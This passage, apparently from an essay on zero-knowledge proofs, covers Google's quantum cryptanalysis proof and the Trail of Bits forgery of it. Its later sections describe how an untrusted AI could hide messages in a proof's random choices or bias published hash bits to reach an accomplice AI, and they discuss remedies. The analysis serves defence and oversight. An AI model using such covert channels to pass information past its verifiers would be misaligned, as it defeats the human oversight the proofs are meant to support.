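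The test inputs came from a hash of the circuit, so Google couldn't simply pick easy ones. By the same arithmetic as in the colouring game, a circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The circuit may still be wrong on up to 1% of inputs, but that would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other researchers to adopt the same practice. Google's team had previously published its circuits in full, but now worried that attackers would use them. It also thought silence was dangerous, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off replacing their cryptography. Publishing an estimate without evidence was risky too, because a false alarm could damage the public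 confidence that a cryptocurrency depends on. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to address all these concerns. It revealed a few general features of the design, but Babbush and colleagues considered them unsurprising because earlier work shared them.

### The forgery and the reproduction

In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* announced that flaws in Google's software, since fixed, had allowed Trail of Bits to produce an accepted proof that it had a better circuit, when it had no such circuit. The flaws were in the program whose run the proof certified, not in the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs, and they didn't affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that these systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than eliminate it. The firm found the flaws only because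 Google had published its checking program and good instructions for using it.

Soundness also depends on cryptography. The final stage of Google's proof uses elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it, which Babbush and colleagues call a practical irony. An untrusted AI could forge such a proof sooner if it were better at breaking cryptography than the people checking its proofs. Nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses announced in December extend to the curves in such proofs. The colouring game can avoid this danger by using commitments that the prover could not change even with unlimited computing power, but a powerful enough verifier could then see inside the boxes.

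On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits that need similar resources to Google's, along with the code to reproduce them, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and up to about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, improved a shared circuit. By 26 July, their best score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, was less than half of Google's. The contest set a slightly easier task, so Long and colleagues also adapted the winning circuit to the full task. The table gives the resources needed for a single point addition, though the counting conventions differ a little.

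| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted circuit | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation was an author of both Google's paper and the report on the contest. In October, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models had found a new design for modular inversion, one of the most resource-intensive steps in a point addition. Google's request for restraint seems to have had little effect.

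### Gidney's objections

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated Schrottenloher and explained why the secret had been so hard to keep. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of adding points on a curve, and it also takes substantial resources in an unrelated quantum algorithm. Four months before the announcement, Google's team had published a way to do that multiplication with less memory. Schrottenloher combined the ideas in the earlier papers, as anyone who read them could have done.

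Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year even without those papers. Announcing a solution but withholding it draws attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that a little publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's announcement led directly to the contest.

Merely knowing that a solution exists can also help people find it. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, criminals and hostile governments learn from a zero-knowledge proof whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

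The objections about attention and knowing that a solution exists apply to any believable announcement. A zero-knowledge proof makes an announcement more believable, so it gives defenders better evidence but also encourages rivals more. Google's proof gave defenders a reliable estimate, but the secrecy gained only two months, and the company did not plan to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography until 2029. Bischoff (2026) wrote in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy "backfired".

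I think that is a little harsh on the method, because there is no sign that anyone extracted the circuits from the proof. The secret got out through earlier papers and other people's work. An AI might find a method with no such precursors, which could take rivals longer to rediscover. But rivals would have their own AI systems to help, and the contest suggests these can make a considerable difference.

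### Messages in the prover's random choices

Google was protecting its own secret. A person who receives a proof from an untrusted AI is concerned instead with what the AI might communicate through it. Ordinary zero knowledge does not protect against this. The simulator imitates a prover who follows the rules, including making certain choices at random, so its existence implies nothing about a prover who makes those choices deliberately.

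In the colouring game, a typical commitment combines the colour with a random number, which the prover reveals when it unlocks the box. If the number has 128 bits, a dishonest prover could replace it with 128 bits of encrypted text. Because the prover doesn't know which boxes the verifier will open, it could put the same piece of text in every box of a round, encrypted differently each time. Over 1,000 rounds, an accomplice with the key would receive 128,000 bits, or about 16,000 characters. That is nearly twice as much as Terrisse thought people should accept from a superintelligence. The verifier would see only numbers that looked random, and the proof would still be valid.

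A message hidden in a zero-knowledge proof, like one hidden in the order of lemmas, can't persuade a person who sees only the word "accepted", but it could reach another AI system. The risk grows as more people keep copies of the proof, and the advantage of a zero-knowledge proof over a bare yes or no is that anyone can have a copy to check.

### Fair zero knowledge

*Fair-Zero Knowledge* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) proposes a remedy for information hidden in valid proofs. Its example is an auctioneer who sells a series of similar prints. Bidders submit encrypted bids, and after each sale the auctioneer proves in zero knowledge who won, keeping the amounts secret. A dishonest auctioneer could generate valid proofs until the first 20 bits of one matched the winning bid, which would take about a million attempts. An accomplice who knew the trick could read the amount and use it in the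 next sale.

Their remedy is to leave the prover no choice of proof. Once the protocol is under way, each theorem has only one acceptable proof, and everyone can confirm this. A promise to take random numbers from a fixed list would not be enough, because the verifiers couldn't tell whether the prover had kept it.

Part of the construction uses square roots in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 21, then 4 has four square roots: 2, 5, 16 and 19. A prover free to send any of them could convey two bits through the choice. The protocol requires the prover to send the smaller of the two roots that pass a simple public test. Here those roots are 5 and 16, so the verifier rejects anything but 5. Real proofs use numbers hundreds of digits long.

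A secure system needs some randomness, so Lepinski and colleagues confine it to a preparatory stage, before anyone has chosen the theorems. The prover can still send hidden messages at that stage, but they can't contain information about proofs of theorems that haven't been chosen. All the verifiers help to generate the prover's secret key, because anyone who had it could read the secret in each later proof. Each verifier therefore sends the prover one private message in a physical envelope, and a single honest verifier can keep the key from the others. After that, the prover may communicate only by public broadcast.

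The guarantee is that no accomplice learns anything except that each theorem is true, as long as an honest verifier accepts every proof. It depends on several further conditions:

- Nobody can efficiently tell which numbers have square roots in this arithmetic without knowing the factors of the number used for division. A quantum computer could do so by finding the factors.
- The prover has only one witness for each theorem, or can't find a second. Three-colouring fails this condition, because shuffling the colours turns one solution into six.
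- An honest verifier monitors everything the prover sends after receiving the first envelope.
- The order of the theorems is fixed, since the prover could otherwise use the order to send a message.

The condition about witnesses is a serious obstacle for Lean. Even the addition theorem has two obvious proofs, and an AI that knew both could choose between two acceptable messages. Fair zero knowledge is much better suited to questions with a unique answer, such as what the smallest prime factor of a number is.

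The guarantee also relies on catching a cheating prover, which may happen too late. A prover that doesn't mind being caught can broadcast the secret in plain text, and although the honest verifier will reject the broadcast, the accomplices will already have read it. With an untrusted AI, it would be safer to put the honest verifier between the AI and everyone else, and let through only the proofs it accepts.

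A simpler arrangement keeps the AI away from the random choices. The AI sends its Lean proof to a sealed computer, where trusted software produces the zero-knowledge proof using its own random numbers. Outsiders have to trust the operator not to leak anything, but not about whether the theorem is true.

The system built by Wang and colleagues still publishes a hash of the Lean proof and the number of declarations in it, and the AI can influence both. It could set the first 20 bits of the hash to any value by trying about a million harmless variations of its proof. The operator can prevent both kinds of influence by mixing a secret random number into the hash and padding every proof to the same number of declarations.
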